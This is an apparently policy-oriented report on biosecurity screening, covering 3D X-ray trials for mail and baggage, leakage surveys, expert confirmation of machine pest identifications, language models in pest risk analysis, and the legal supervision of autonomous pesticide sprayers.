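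These trials support the claim that 3D images are easier to read, but they are weaker evidence of how many items officers would find at work. In the 40-bag trials, 31 bags contained risk material, compared with about 0.5 percent of non-letter mail in late 2019, and people tend to miss more when targets are rare. Staff also differed by as much as 20 percent in how well they identified risk material, so choosing and training the people who read the images may matter about as much as choosing the scanner.

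The Inspector-General of Biosecurity also obtained monthly figures for express mail in Melbourne, where both methods were in ordinary use from July to December 2021. Adding up the six months gives these totals:

| | 3D X-ray | 2D X-ray and detector dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Items screened | 119,943 | 113,679 |
| Items inspected | 5,742 | 1,615 |
| Detections | 912 | 285 |
| Detections per 1,000 items screened | 7.6 | 2.5 |
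| Share of inspected items with a detection | 15.9% | 17.6% |

Officers using 3D did make about three times as many detections per item screened, but they also inspected more than three times as many items, and their inspections were slightly less likely to find something. The older methods had a higher success rate per inspection in five of the six months. This contradicts the department's claim that 3D leads to fewer and more accurate inspections, at least for this mail centre and period.

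The Inspector-General gave considerable weight to the success rate per inspection, but it is not a good measure of sensitivity either, because officers can raise it by opening only the most obvious parcels and letting doubtful ones through. Measuring sensitivity requires knowing how many prohibited items remained in the mail after each kind of screening. The department had not run the surveys of cleared items that would show this, so it could not tell whether the 3D line was better at catching prohibited goods or simply received mail containing more of them.

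The department's report on its earlier mail trial covered only August to December 2019, when the share of inspections that led to a seizure rose from 18 to 41 percent, and left out the following months. The department told the Inspector-General that the pandemic and the scanner's move had distorted the later data. The Inspector-General accepted that the move had affected the results, but not that this justified omitting them. Over the whole trial, officers needed 6.1 inspections per detection with 3D scanning and 5 with 2D scanning and dogs.

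Detections of high-risk items did not clearly improve either. Melbourne's express line averaged 125 a month in the year of the trial, down from 170 the year before. The estimated share of non-compliant articles intercepted there was almost unchanged, at 70 percent compared with 68 percent the year before.

The Inspector-General concluded that the department might have deployed the 3D scanners too early, because their main advantage depends on an algorithm that was not ready. A 3D machine can scan 1,800 to 2,000 items an hour, compared with 800 for a 2D machine, but if an officer has to read every image, screening can go only as fast as the officer reads. Each 3D machine cost about A$2 million to install in a mail centre, while a 2D unit cost about A$100,000 to buy.

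A contract signed in October 2021 called for the algorithm to detect about 80 percent of fruit, 70 percent of meat and seafood, and 60 percent of plants and vegetables by June 2023, with false positives below 12 percent. The department's benchmark for operational use was 80 percent detection with 20 percent false positives, so only the fruit target met it. The Inspector-General judged that an algorithm at these levels could help officers read images but could not work alone. He also objected to the department calling it "fully operational" once officers were using it to inform decisions. No figures for the algorithm's actual performance by 2023 appear to be public.

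### Bags screened before passengers collect them

Airports can scan bags before their owners reach the arrivals hall. The Department of Agriculture's *3D x-ray trial to add another dimension to airport biosecurity*, a media release from September 2023, describes 3D scanners built into the baggage systems at Brisbane and Melbourne airports. Officers read the images in a remote room, with help from detection algorithms, and staff can trace a suspicious bag from the carousel to the inspection area. The department began testing in August 2023 and expected to start passenger trials in mid-2024, but it does not appear to have published detection results from them.

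Showing officers only the alerts is appealing because reading every image would take 6 to 12 officers for each scanner. That figure follows from the Inspector-General's estimates that a flight brings 500 to 1,000 bags, that staff have about 30 minutes to screen them, and that an officer needs 20 seconds per image. Even if officers read every image, the scanners would miss cabin bags, which account for roughly one-third of air traveller detections.

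Xinhua's *AI helps detect smuggled seahorses, shark fins in airport scans* (2026) reports on a study of smuggled wildlife, rather than plants, led by Macquarie University in Sydney. The researchers trained an algorithm for 3D airport scanners on nearly 300 scans of seized wildlife products, some wrapped in tin or hidden in toys. The algorithm detected 95 percent of shark fins, 96 percent of seahorses and 86 percent of sea cucumbers.

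These rates are well above the Australian contract's targets, but the two are hard to compare. The researchers packed the bags themselves. They acknowledged false positives as a limitation, but Xinhua does not give the rate. The lead author, Vanessa Pirotta, said her team could imitate only smuggling methods that officials had already detected. An algorithm trained this way may do badly on the methods that currently work best for smugglers. Pirotta did not see the algorithm as a replacement for people or dogs.

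*Airline security in the cloud* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State helped develop a system that analyses checked bags while travellers are flying to the United States. Officials would have hours instead of seconds to examine an image, but a system made for airline security may be little use for finding fruit such as mangoes.

At Frankfurt Airport, software marks prohibited items on more than 50 scanners and staff make the final decisions, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints*. The software company SeeTrue (2026) promotes an arrangement called "Image on Alarm Only", which divides the work in the same way as the trans-Tasman plan. The company claims that the arrangement has increased throughput at airports, but throughput doesn't measure how many prohibited items get past screening.

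### When to refer an item to an officer

An authority that cannot inspect everything needs a rule for deciding which items to refer to an officer. Let *p* be the probability that an item is prohibited, given its origin, the scan and anything else known about it. Let *L* be the average loss if a prohibited item gets through, and *C* the cost of an inspection, including the delay to a harmless parcel.

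Clearing the item has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Inspecting it costs *C*, assuming for now that an inspection always finds prohibited material. The authority should therefore refer the item when

*p* × *L* > *C*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *C* divided by *L*. If inspections find only a share *s* of prohibited items, the benefit shrinks accordingly and the condition becomes *s* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

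Suppose an inspection costs $10 and a missed item causes an average loss of $2,000. The authority should then inspect any parcel with more than a 0.5 percent chance of containing something prohibited, because the expected loss from letting it through exceeds the cost of opening it. Inspections can therefore be worthwhile even when most alerts are wrong.

The loss is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. Most smuggled plants probably do no damage, but a very few may start an outbreak that costs millions. If the average loss is $10,000, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. The loss also varies with the item, so a 1 percent chance of a live plant from a country with a serious disease may justify an inspection when a 1 percent chance of a wooden souvenir does not. The Australian department makes a rough allowance for this by dividing goods into "high risk" and "risk" categories,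 which a single alert threshold for all goods would not do.

### A hypothetical 100,000 parcels

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 parcels arrive and 1,000 of them (1 percent) contain something prohibited. The algorithm has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, so it flags 800 of the prohibited parcels and 4,950 of the 99,000 compliant ones. Of these 5,750 alerts, 13.9 percent are correct. The algorithm clears the other 94,250 parcels, including 200 prohibited ones.

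With an inspection cost of $10 and a loss of $2,000, a flagged parcel has an expected loss of about $278 and is well worth opening. A parcel without an alert has a 0.21 percent chance of being prohibited and an expected loss of about $4, so under the rule the officer should clear it. But if the loss is $10,000, that parcel's expected loss rises to about $21, and the authority should open parcels without alerts too. Whether to clear them therefore depends on the loss the pest could cause as well as on the algorithm.

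If officers see only the flagged images and recognise 90 percent of the prohibited items among them, they seize 720 and miss 80. The algorithm cleared another 200, so 280 prohibited items get through. Together, the algorithm and the officers catch 72 percent, which is lower than the algorithm's 80 percent or the officers' 90 percent.

Officers who read every flagged image perfectly would catch the 80 prohibited parcels they now miss, but the 200 that the algorithm doesn't flag would still get through. Raising the algorithm's sensitivity from 80 to 90 percent, with the same officers, would reduce the total missed from 280 to 190. If an authority shows its officers only alerts, the whole check can't catch a larger share of prohibited parcels than the algorithm flags.

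The Australian contract's target for plants and vegetables would lower the limit. If its 60 percent detection accuracy means sensitivity, and the false alarm rate is just under 12 percent, the algorithm would produce almost 12,500 alerts, fewer than 5 percent of them correct. It would also clear 400 prohibited parcels, twice as many as before.

Looking at an image costs far less than opening a parcel, so the two steps should have different thresholds. At 20 seconds per image and $60 an hour, each look costs about 33 cents. If officers who looked at the unflagged images spotted half of the prohibited items the algorithm had missed, each look would prevent an average loss of about $2. Opening 5 percent of the harmless parcels by mistake would add about 50 cents to the cost per image. Looking at every unflagged image would therefore be worthwhile, even though opening every unflagged parcel would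 not.

Time is the obstacle to reading every image, because reading all 100,000 takes about 556 hours, while reading the 5,750 flagged ones takes about 32. An authority that lacks the staff to read them all could lower the alert threshold for showing an image and let officers decide which parcels to open. Officers would see more false alarms on the screen but would not necessarily open more parcels needlessly.

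Even then, screening would miss some small seeds, because ordinary X-rays can pass through them and leave nothing in the image for an officer or an algorithm to find. This is a large gap, since Willis reports that seeds made up as much as 70 percent of mail seizures in peak periods. The department has been developing a separate low-energy scanner for seeds.

### Measuring leakage with random inspections

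The authority in the example does not know that it has missed 200 parcels. Its records show 5,750 alerts and 720 seizures, and they would look much the same if the algorithm had missed 20 parcels or 2,000. To find out, officers have to open a random sample of the 94,250 cleared parcels. In Australia this is called a leakage survey or an endpoint survey.

If a share *q* of the cleared parcels is prohibited, the chance that a sample of *n* parcels contains no prohibited ones is about (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Here *q* is 200 divided by 94,250, or 0.212 percent. Officers who open about 1,410 parcels and overlook nothing therefore have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one prohibited item. If they overlook a fifth of the prohibited items, they need to open about 1,760 for the same chance.

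Finding one prohibited item proves there is leakage but does not measure it well. A sample of 1,410 parcels would contain three prohibited ones on average. If officers found exactly three, their best estimate would be about 200 missed parcels in total, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 40 to almost 590. Estimating the total to within a quarter of its true value would take a sample of roughly 29,000. A small survey can reveal a serious failure, but comparing two scanners requires a much larger one.

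The officers should also sample the flagged parcels that their colleagues cleared. If those colleagues correctly dismissed all 4,950 false alarms, they cleared 5,030 parcels in total, 80 of them prohibited. Because missed items are more concentrated in this group, about 190 inspections give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Keeping the two samples separate shows whether the misses come mainly from the algorithm or from the people reading its alerts. The two problems need different remedies.

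ISPM 31, the international standard on sampling consignments, applies the same reasoning to the units within a consignment. An NPPO chooses the level of infestation it wants to detect and the confidence it wants, allows for pests that inspectors overlook, and calculates how many units to examine. For example, if 1 percent of the fruit in a large consignment is infested, an inspector needs to examine about 300 pieces for a 95 percent chance of including at least one infested piece. The result determines what happens to that consignment, whereas a leakage survey measures the screening system and does not directly affect the 92,840 cleared parcels that nobody opened.

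Random inspections are useful mainly for the information they provide about all the other parcels, including examples of smuggling methods missing from the algorithm's training data. They look wasteful by the referral rule, because opening 1,410 parcels at $10 each costs $14,100 and prevents about $6,000 in losses. A manager who judged them only by their seizures would probably cut them first when staff were short.

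The sample also has to be random, and officers have to inspect it with a different method from the one being tested. If they put cleared parcels through the same scanner, it would miss the same seeds again. EPPO recommends random luggage checks in addition to risk-based ones, even on low-risk flights. Without random checks, an authority would learn only about the flights it already suspected.

According to Australia's surveys, screening at Sydney intercepted an average of 72 percent of non-compliant items in express mail from January 2018 to June 2020, but only 18 percent in "Other Articles", by far the largest class of mail screened. The Inspector-General of Biosecurity questioned why the department had installed its 3D scanners on express lines, where interception was already relatively high. Express mail may contain more fresh meat, which could make each missed item more serious, but the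 Inspector-General saw no analysis comparing the overall risk of the two classes.

The figures for travellers were worse. In January 2020, Australian officers detected 2,981 people carrying goods that broke the rules, and surveys suggested that between 39,134 and 90,494 others got through. Up to 80 percent of the undetected travellers generally left by the direct exit, after declaring nothing and matching no risk profile, while about 3 percent went through the X-ray stream. Better scanners or more careful reading of images would therefore have made little difference, because most of the undetected travellers' bags were never scanned.

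The Inspector-General considered it possible that staff surveyed riskier travellers more often than others, which could make the estimates too high. In December 2020 the department replaced its monthly reports of undetected travellers with dashboards that tracked its activity. The Inspector-General urged the department to include estimates of undetected risk in a new dashboard it was planning.

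## Expert confirmation of pest identifications and risk analyses

When border screening finds a seed or an insect, what happens to the goods depends largely on which species it is identified as. Wang's *Leadership and innovation in seed identification* gives the example of wild oat, a noxious weed under Canada's Seeds Act, and false wild oat, which looks much like it but is unregulated. Confusing the two can delay a lawful seed lot or help a weed spread.

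A pest identification at a port can lead to an order to treat, destroy or return the goods. Inside the United States, an identification can also lead to the authorisation of federal spending, which APHIS (2018) gives as the main reason for confirming identifications centrally.

A first detection can also close export markets, because other countries may restrict produce from the affected area before anyone knows how far the pest has spread. Growers could therefore lose markets because of a false positive. APHIS's *Official Notification of Plant Pest Identifications to State Departments of Agriculture* (2008), last amended in March 2025, allows the agency to pause notification while it evaluates the effects on trade and industry. During the pause, only authorised recipients, including plant health officials in the affected state, learn the result.

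### Image matches and official diagnoses

An image classifier returns the name on its list that best fits a photograph. In an official diagnosis, people employed or authorised by the NPPO identify the species of a specimen and record how they reached their conclusion.

The international standard for identifying regulated pests is ISPM 27, the IPPC's *Diagnostic protocols for regulated pests* (2006). It sets out what a diagnostic protocol must contain, and its annexes are the protocols for particular pests. Douglas, Cognato and Barr (2018), in *Diagnostic Protocol 27. Diagnostic Protocols for Regulated Pests*, cover 11 regulated species of *Ips*, bark beetles that are a major cause of detained shipments of wood products and goods packed in wood.

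A protocol describes where to look for the pest, how to extract it, which features or laboratory tests identify it, and how to rule out similar species. Where relevant, it gives each method's sensitivity, reproducibility and specificity (the share of other organisms the method correctly excludes). Some methods need controls, which are known positive and negative samples tested alongside the suspect one. The laboratory records its methods, controls and results, the supporting measurements or photographs and, where appropriate, the name of the person responsible.

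ISPM 27 is written for pest identification by an expert, such as an entomologist or a virologist, or by a competent member of staff with specific training. It also allows protocols to include quick methods that give a preliminary indication of identity, which the laboratory must confirm later. An automated classifier fits most naturally among these quick methods. The standard does not forbid a larger role, since NPPOs may use methods outside the protocols, but a trading partner would have good reason to ask for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity before accepting its results.

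Both a specialist's diagnosis and a classifier's image match can start from a photograph. American port identifiers have sent digital images to specialists for decades, and APHIS's *Remote Pest Identification Program* dates its first imaging systems to 1996. The specialist has the authority to make the identification official and can ask for another angle or the insect itself, while a classifier has to work with the image it receives.

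### From a trap photograph to an official report

Suppose a camera trap in Ohio photographs a moth, and a classifier identifies it as the Old World bollworm, a serious crop pest. The bollworm is very hard to tell from the corn earworm, a common American moth. Specialists normally separate the adults by dissecting them or testing their DNA, so even a specialist may be unable to tell from the photograph which moth it is.

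APHIS's *Plant Pest Sample Submission for Confirmatory Identification from State Collaborators* (2021) requires a qualified expert or laboratory to make a preliminary identification before a state collaborator submits a sample, because the agency lacks the resources to screen every one. A classifier's alert therefore does not start the federal procedure by itself, and someone in Ohio has to retrieve the moth and examine it. If the trap photographs insects without keeping them, the investigation may end with the alert.

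If the state's expert also suspects a bollworm, the state sends a form to the State Plant Health Director, the federal agency's representative there. The director's office opens a record and issues a routing receipt with the confirming laboratory's address, and the state ships the moth there with the receipt. APHIS's *Taxonomic Support for Surveys* (2025) has submitters consider whether the species would be new to the state or the continental United States, and whether official action depends on the answer.

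The laboratory reports to National Identification Services, an APHIS office that always has final authority over the identification, even when an outside expert made it. The result can be positive, negative or inconclusive. Programme staff then notify the state. APHIS tells its survey partners that confirmation must come before any federal response to the detection, and before anyone enters the species in the national pest database as a new state or county record.

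Undated USDA slides describe a shorter chain at American ports. An identifier with authority for the species decides on the spot. Otherwise, the identification is preliminary and goes to a national specialist, who is supposed to answer within 24 hours if cargo is on hold. Many of these cases involve familiar pests in perishable cargo.

Australia adds a check that the American procedure lacks. For a suspected emergency plant pest, Plant Health Australia's *Diagnosis of suspect Emergency Plant Pests* (2014) has a general diagnostician examine the sample first, then a specialist if needed. A national committee then picks a second laboratory to confirm the result independently, or an overseas expert if no Australian laboratory can do it. If both specialists had seen the same classifier's suggestion, their identifications would be less independent, so the second laboratory should probably receive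 the specimen without that suggestion.

### A species the classifier has never learned

The bollworm was at least on the classifier's list. The classifier will normally give an insect from an unlisted species the name of a listed one. Because of how the software calculates confidence scores, these misidentifications often don't get the low score that would warn a reviewer.

Most image classifiers give each listed species a raw score, raise the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divide each result by the total. The software displays the resulting shares as probabilities. These always add up to 100 percent across the listed species, so no probability is left for "none of these".

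A classifier for three weeds might give a seed raw scores of 6, 2 and 1, which convert to shares of 97.6, 1.8 and 0.7 percent after rounding. A seed from a fourth species might fit all three weeds badly and score 1, −3 and −4. Each score is exactly 5 lower, so the shares are identical, and the analyst again reads 97.6 percent. The percentage shows how much better the seed fits the first weed than the other two, even if it fits none of them well.

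Developers can use the discarded total to detect unfamiliar objects. Its natural logarithm is about 6.0 for the first seed and 1.0 for the second, and a low value suggests that the object is unfamiliar. This is the usual basis of an "energy" check. Chiranjeevi, Sadaati and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning powered real-time identification of insects using citizen science data*, added an energy-based check to InsectNet, a classifier for 2,526 insect species. Among other things, they worried that it would identify an invasive insect it had not been trained on as a harmless one. When an image fails the check, InsectNet shows a warning with its prediction, so the reviewer still sees a name.

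An energy check works best on things that look odd, such as a blurred photograph or a berry that resembles a ladybird. An invasive beetle that closely resembles a native one can get high raw scores and pass the check. This is the worst case for plant health because the look-alikes are often the species that matter most.

InsectNet also offers a set of possible names instead of a single one. The set grows when the identification is less certain. Its developers configured the method to include the right species at least 97.5 percent of the time. For one image of a cabbage looper, a common moth, the set contained two closely related species, which gives a specialist a useful starting point. But the guarantee assumes that new specimens resemble those used to calibrate the method, and it does not cover species missing from the classifier's list, since they cannot appear in any set.

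### Tests under changed conditions

A laboratory that wants to rely on a classifier needs accuracy results for specimens, cameras and lighting like its own, because most published figures come from images much like the training images.

Pinheiro, Herrera and colleagues (March 2026), in *Automated identification of Ichneumonoidea wasps via YOLO-based deep learning*, randomly divided 3,556 photographs of museum specimens, using 70 percent for training and keeping 544 for the final test. The better of two models identified the correct family in 96.14 percent of the test images and got about 21 wrong. The test images were new to the model but came from the same collection as the training images, so the test did not show how it performs under different conditions. The task was also easier than a quarantine identification, because the model had to distinguish only 11 families, and one family of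 wasps can contain more than 25,000 species. Pinheiro and colleagues propose using the model for triage, to sort bulk samples and route each specimen to the right specialist, and their evidence suits that purpose.

*Seed Classification*, an undated account by staff at the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's laboratory, describes photographing 15 species of seed at three magnifications, with 2, 8 or 15 seeds in each image. The staff trained separate models at each magnification and tested them on all three. Preliminary accuracy stayed above 90 percent, which suggests that the models can tolerate a modest change in magnification. The test did not cover other changes, such as a different laboratory's microscope or broken and dirty seeds.

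In another experiment in the same account, a model for thistle and wheat seeds scored above 95 percent, and about 93 percent after the laboratory added five kinds of canola to the dataset. This shows that the list of species can grow with little loss of accuracy. The staff took the result as a sign that the model could handle new species, but the experiment does not show how it would handle a seed from a species that nobody has added.

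InsectNet's figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a high average can hide low accuracy for some species. Overall accuracy was 96.4 percent, but it was below 80 percent for 3.4 percent of species, many of which had fewer than 1,000 training images. Accuracy was 92 percent for the Old World bollworm and 100 percent for several other invasive pests. Quarantine pests are often rare in photographs because they are not yet common where people take pictures, which is also why they are quarantine pests.

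### What Nachet does and what analysts still do

Nachet, the agency's seed tool, works with a digital microscope. An analyst photographs seeds and uploads the image. The software draws a red box around each seed and attaches a species name and a probability score, and the analyst can review each identification.

In October 2025 the tool covered 27 species with accuracy of 80 to 98 percent, according to slides by Wang and Calkins. The developers generally trained it on 100 to 400 seeds of each species and validated it on another 50 to 100, so the accuracy for any one species is quite uncertain. If the tool gets 48 of 50 seeds right, its measured accuracy is 96 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 86 to more than 99 percent. The later range of 85 to 97 percent, for a list that was about to reach nearly 60 species, is therefore not clear evidence that the tool had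 improved.

Wang and Calkins write that success requires training data similar to the end use. To help, private laboratories accredited by the agency are sharing their own seed images, which should make the training data more varied. The long-term aim is to cover every quarantine weed seed of Canada's major trading partners.

Finding the weed seeds is still a large part of the work. Analysts search samples of at least 25,000 crop seeds using physical traits alone, according to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency. The microscope images in the October study showed up to eight seeds each, so photographing a whole sample would take more than 3,000 images. For now, an analyst with a microscope presumably has to pick out the suspicious seeds before Nachet can identify them. The agency is also working on an imager that records 19 wavelengths of light and can use a conveyor belt, which could eventually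 take over more of the search.

The analyst also has to recognise seeds outside Nachet's list, and can compare them with more than 21,000 reference specimens in the national seed herbarium. Some seeds may need DNA testing. According to *Is playing a game of “Spot the Difference” the key to outsmarting weeds?*, published by the federal innovation department (ISED), a marker the agency is testing can distinguish 11 species of pigweed, whose seeds can contaminate canola exports.

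### Sightings from iNaturalist

The agency uses the sightings it scrapes from iNaturalist differently, as signs that a pest may have arrived. They appear on a dashboard of plant pest reports, which saves staff from searching by hand. iNaturalist's users identify each other's photographs by consensus, and neither they nor the website act for the NPPO. For an official finding, somebody has to visit the site and collect a specimen. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Infographic* on its 2021–22 work describes how inspectors submit specimens from the agency's surveys and laboratory staff identify them.

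Amateurs can still considerably reduce a laboratory's workload. In a 2020 study of Find-A-Pest, a reporting app in New Zealand, Pawson and colleagues found that members of the public identified 79.4 percent of the reports and were right 95.5 percent of the time. More than half of the reports concerned priority species with fact sheets in the app, so the identifiers could compare the photographs with those. An unexpected insect would be harder to identify.

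Experts also have to account for gaps in scraped data. People upload more photographs from cities and parks than from remote forests, and more photographs of butterflies than of root nematodes. A lack of records is therefore poor evidence that a pest is absent.

### The CLEAR criteria and a seed classifier

The agency judges possible uses of AI in pest risk analysis by consistency, legality, explainability, augmentation and reproducibility (CLEAR). Corbett and Murray turn these criteria into four questions: whether a valid, effective and deterministic method already exists, whether the AI method is explainable to stakeholders and defensible in Canadian law, whether its results are consistent and reproducible, and whether it substantially improves the agency's ability to protect plant health. The first question is not part of CLEAR, but it can rule out a project before anyone considers the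 others. For example, if a DNA test already separates two weeds cheaply and reliably, a camera that does so less well adds little.

Nachet does fairly well on consistency and reproducibility. A fixed version of an ordinary classifier will give the same image the same name, whereas two analysts may disagree. But a second photograph of the same seed may get a different name, and the name given to the first photograph may change after the developers add thirty species. To reproduce a result later, the agency would need the image, the model version and preferably the seed.

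Explaining an identification is harder, because a probability score doesn't include the reasons for it. Pinheiro and colleagues used heat maps to show which parts of a wasp influenced their model, and in some images the map highlighted the forewing, where taxonomists look for a vein that separates the two main families. That is reassuring, but the maps don't show how the model weighted those features. An analyst can tell an exporter that a seed has a surface pattern that the similar species lacks. As long as the analyst checks this independently, the agency can defend the identification without explaining Nachet.

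Having analysts examine the seeds also solves most of the legal problem, because the finding is then the analyst's. If analysts accepted the classifier's names without examining the seeds, the agency would have to defend the classifier, which is wrong 3 to 15 percent of the time according to the latest figures.

Nachet could save time on the species it covers and help train new analysts, but it does not replace someone who can identify 300 species. On present evidence, it meets the criteria as an assistant for the species it covers, but not as the sole identifier of a quarantine weed.

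### Language models in pest risk analysis

Pest risk analysis is much less suited to full automation, because its estimates are often based on a few studies of related species in other climates. A language model can still produce a fluent draft in minutes.

Corbett and Murray compare such a model with a human expert in a table that covers only Microsoft's Copilot assistant in September 2025. In their assessment, the assistant answers only the question it is given, whereas an expert considers whether it is the right question. The assistant also accepts information without scrutiny, cannot take the situation into account, uses incorrect sources and regularly fails to give appropriate references. Its results vary from one attempt to the next.

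The table gives no test results or examples, and it slightly overstates the experts' strengths. It lists reproducible conclusions as one of those strengths and peer review as a limit on their bias, but experts sometimes disagree with each other, and an agency could send a machine's draft to peer review too.

Some of these criticisms are more dated than others. Missing references are a fault of a particular product, and a product that searches the literature and links to its sources may largely have fixed it, though a real paper may still not support the sentence that cites it. Models also differ in how readily they flag problems in their instructions or sources, so an assessment from September 2025 is weak evidence about a current model. Variation in answers is more persistent, because language models normally generate words partly at random. Developers can reduce this randomness, but a small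 change in the request can still change the answer.

An agency could find out which faults remain by testing a current AI assistant on analyses that experts have already finished. It could insert a false claim into the source material, ask a question that omits the pest's main pathway, and repeat each request ten times. Differences in wording between the answers would not matter much, but if the assistant rated the chance of establishment as low six times and medium four times, the agency would have no rating it could use.

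Consistency matters legally because World Trade Organization rules bar a country from discriminating arbitrarily between trading partners where similar conditions prevail. If a model rated the same beetle as a medium risk from one country and a high risk from another, only because its output varied from one day to the next, the second country would have a fair complaint. A saved copy of the draft would show what the model wrote, but would not justify the difference.

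When a language model drafts a risk analysis, it can give reasons for its ratings, which a seed classifier does not. These reasons can mislead a reviewer because they may read well but are not necessarily what produced the rating. A reviewer who finds them plausible has not yet checked any evidence. The expert needs to check the sources and set the ratings, preferably before reading the model's.

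Language models do best when they assist experts. Corbett and Murray are "cautiously optimistic" and expect gains in some analytical and writing tasks, provided trained experts apply their own knowledge. Translating foreign studies, extracting host plants into a table and finding contradictions in a long draft would meet the criteria reasonably well, since an expert can check each result against its source. Experts should still choose the question and judge the risk, even if later assistants have none of Copilot's faults, because the agency has to defend the result to the countries it affects.

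### Scarce specialists and confirmation by sample

The experts needed for this confirmation are in short supply. The Canadian agency reports a shortage of expert seed analysts, and its workload is growing as the country seeks new export markets. *Diagnostic laboratory networking* (Africander, 2026), a paper for the plant health treaty's governing body, draws on interviews with specialists from several regions. Some countries had good laboratories while others had too few resources, and the interviewees insisted that NPPOs keep primary regulatory authority. The paper lists AI-assisted analysis among the opportunities for laboratory networks.

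Classifiers can also make the shortage worse. Suppose 500 camera traps each photograph 20 insects a day. If the software mistakes other insects for the target pest in 0.5 percent of the 10,000 images, specialists will have 50 false detections to check each day. Participants at the NAPPO symposium wanted experts to confirm AI identifications, but an authority that required this for every image would soon have more images than its experts could check.

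ISPM 27 offers a way to ration expert checks. It ranks the circumstances of diagnosis by how reliable the result must be, from routine work on a widely established pest to a find in goods from a country that declares itself free of the pest. Australia's guidelines similarly allow quick validated tests for survey samples, with quality checks on the results. These ideas and the weaknesses of classifiers suggest the following division.

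| Machine identification | Reasonable confirmation |
|---|---|
| First record in a country or state | A specialist examines the specimen and a second laboratory repeats the diagnosis |
| Pest in goods from a country declared free of it | A specialist confirms each case |
| Any name that would lead to destruction or a refused shipment | A specialist confirms each case before the action |
| Specimen that triggers a warning or resembles a quarantine pest | A specialist examines each one |
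| More finds inside a known outbreak area, with no new action against a grower | Specialists check a random sample |
| Widely established pest in a routine survey | Specialists check a random sample |
| Insect or seed that the classifier names as harmless | Specialists check a random sample |

The last row carries the most risk, because an unfamiliar invader would end up there. Finding no mistakes in a random sample of 300 would suggest an error rate below about 1 percent, but if only one insect in 10,000 belongs to the dangerous species, the sample will almost certainly not include one.

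A laboratory can partly solve this by mixing known specimens of the quarantine pest, and of similar species missing from the classifier's list, into its routine work. If the classifier labels 18 of 20 hidden specimens as harmless, the laboratory has found a failure that thousands of routine checks might not reveal. It should repeat the test whenever the developers change the model or the camera, and return to having specialists confirm every identification until the new results are in.

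## Supervising and stopping machines that apply pesticides

A sprayer that recognises weeds with a camera acts on each identification almost at once, so a person may have only seconds to stop it. A pest specialist, by contrast, can spend a day examining a specimen while the cargo waits.

### Whether to treat, where to spray and when to stop

Before any machine enters a field, a farmer or adviser normally decides whether to treat it. The label limits that choice, and the law also limits who may apply more dangerous products.

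Machines now make much of the decision about where to spray. *DPR's Approach to Emerging Technologies*, Emily Bryson's presentation for California's Department of Pesticide Regulation, describes a robot called Solix that continuously scouts a field for young weeds and sprays them. Its maker claims it saves up to 95 percent of herbicide. Another system, Smart Apply, uses lidar (laser ranging) to sense foliage and open individual nozzles. It halves pesticide use on average and cuts drift by up to 87 percent, according to research by the US Department of Agriculture and several universities. But a machine that uses less pesticide can still spray where the law forbids it. If a label prohibits spraying within 10 metres of a stream, the machine must not spray a weed 5 metres from the water, even if it has identified the weed correctly.

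Deciding to continue spraying is separate from deciding to start, because a lawful application can become unlawful partway through. Under section 6614 of California's pesticide regulations, nobody may start or continue spraying when there is a reasonable possibility of contaminating people not involved in the work or damaging a neighbour's crops, animals or property. The applicator must assess the equipment, weather and surroundings before and during spraying.

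| Decision | Pesticide label | Operator's licence | Machinery law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to treat | Limits the crops, doses and conditions | For restricted products, a certified person must apply or supervise | Does not apply |
| Where to spray | Can set distances from water and other sensitive places | Makes a trained person answerable for following the label | In the EU, equipment must deposit the product on the target and prevent drift |
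| Whether to continue | Can set limits on wind and other conditions | The applicator must recognise when conditions have become unsafe | In the EU, an operator must be able to stop the spray immediately |

Responsibility for a driverless sprayer is split. Bryson's department has historically regulated the people on and around the equipment and the pesticide it applies but, with some exceptions, not the equipment itself. She acknowledges that this becomes more complicated when AI decides how, where and what to apply.

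### Certified applicators and absent drivers

The US Environmental Protection Agency classifies some products as restricted-use pesticides because they could be especially harmful. Only certified applicators and people they directly supervise may apply them. J. J. Keller's *Standards for certification of private applicators* reproduces the federal standards for farmers, who must know how to prevent drift, how the law protects workers and what duties they have to the people they supervise. Many common weedkillers are not restricted, so this rule does not affect a robot that applies only those.

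Under the federal definition, a certified applicator can directly supervise a pesticide application without being on site, unless the label requires it. A competent person applies the pesticide under the certified applicator's control, following instructions for that particular use, and the certified applicator must be available if needed. An earlier version of the federal rules linked the applicator's availability to the hazard, so a more dangerous job called for closer supervision.

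Remote supervision works because a competent person is next to the sprayer and can close a valve while calling the supervisor. With a driverless sprayer, there may be no one next to it. If a certified farmer starts the sprayer from her kitchen and monitors it, the natural reading is that she is applying the pesticide herself with a remote tool. If an uncertified employee starts it while the farmer is in town, the employee is the competent person, and the farmer must have given instructions and be available.

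A sprayer that starts itself at four in the morning is much harder to fit into the rule. The machine cannot be the competent person, and a sleeping farmer is not available in practice. She could argue that she made the application the evening before, when she set the schedule, but this would turn a duty to supervise into a duty to plan. It would also conflict with California's duty to assess conditions during spraying.

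The federal definition sets no response time either. Being reachable within ten minutes may be enough when somebody in the field can stop the sprayer. If nobody is there, a machine moving at 3 metres per second would spray another 1.8 kilometres of crop in those ten minutes.

### The European supervisor

European machinery law deals more directly with machines that have no driver. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The Northern Ireland Assembly notes that it will also apply in Northern Ireland. The regulation sets design requirements that manufacturers must meet before selling a sprayer.

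The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions in its working area without permanent interaction from an operator. The supervisor is the person responsible for watching over the machinery. The supervisory function is the remote link through which the supervisor receives information and alerts and gives "limited orders". The definition describes this surveillance as non-permanent, so the supervisor does not have to watch continuously.

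Because the supervisor may be looking elsewhere, the supervisor's link to the machine must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, including impending ones, that require intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the link is inactive.

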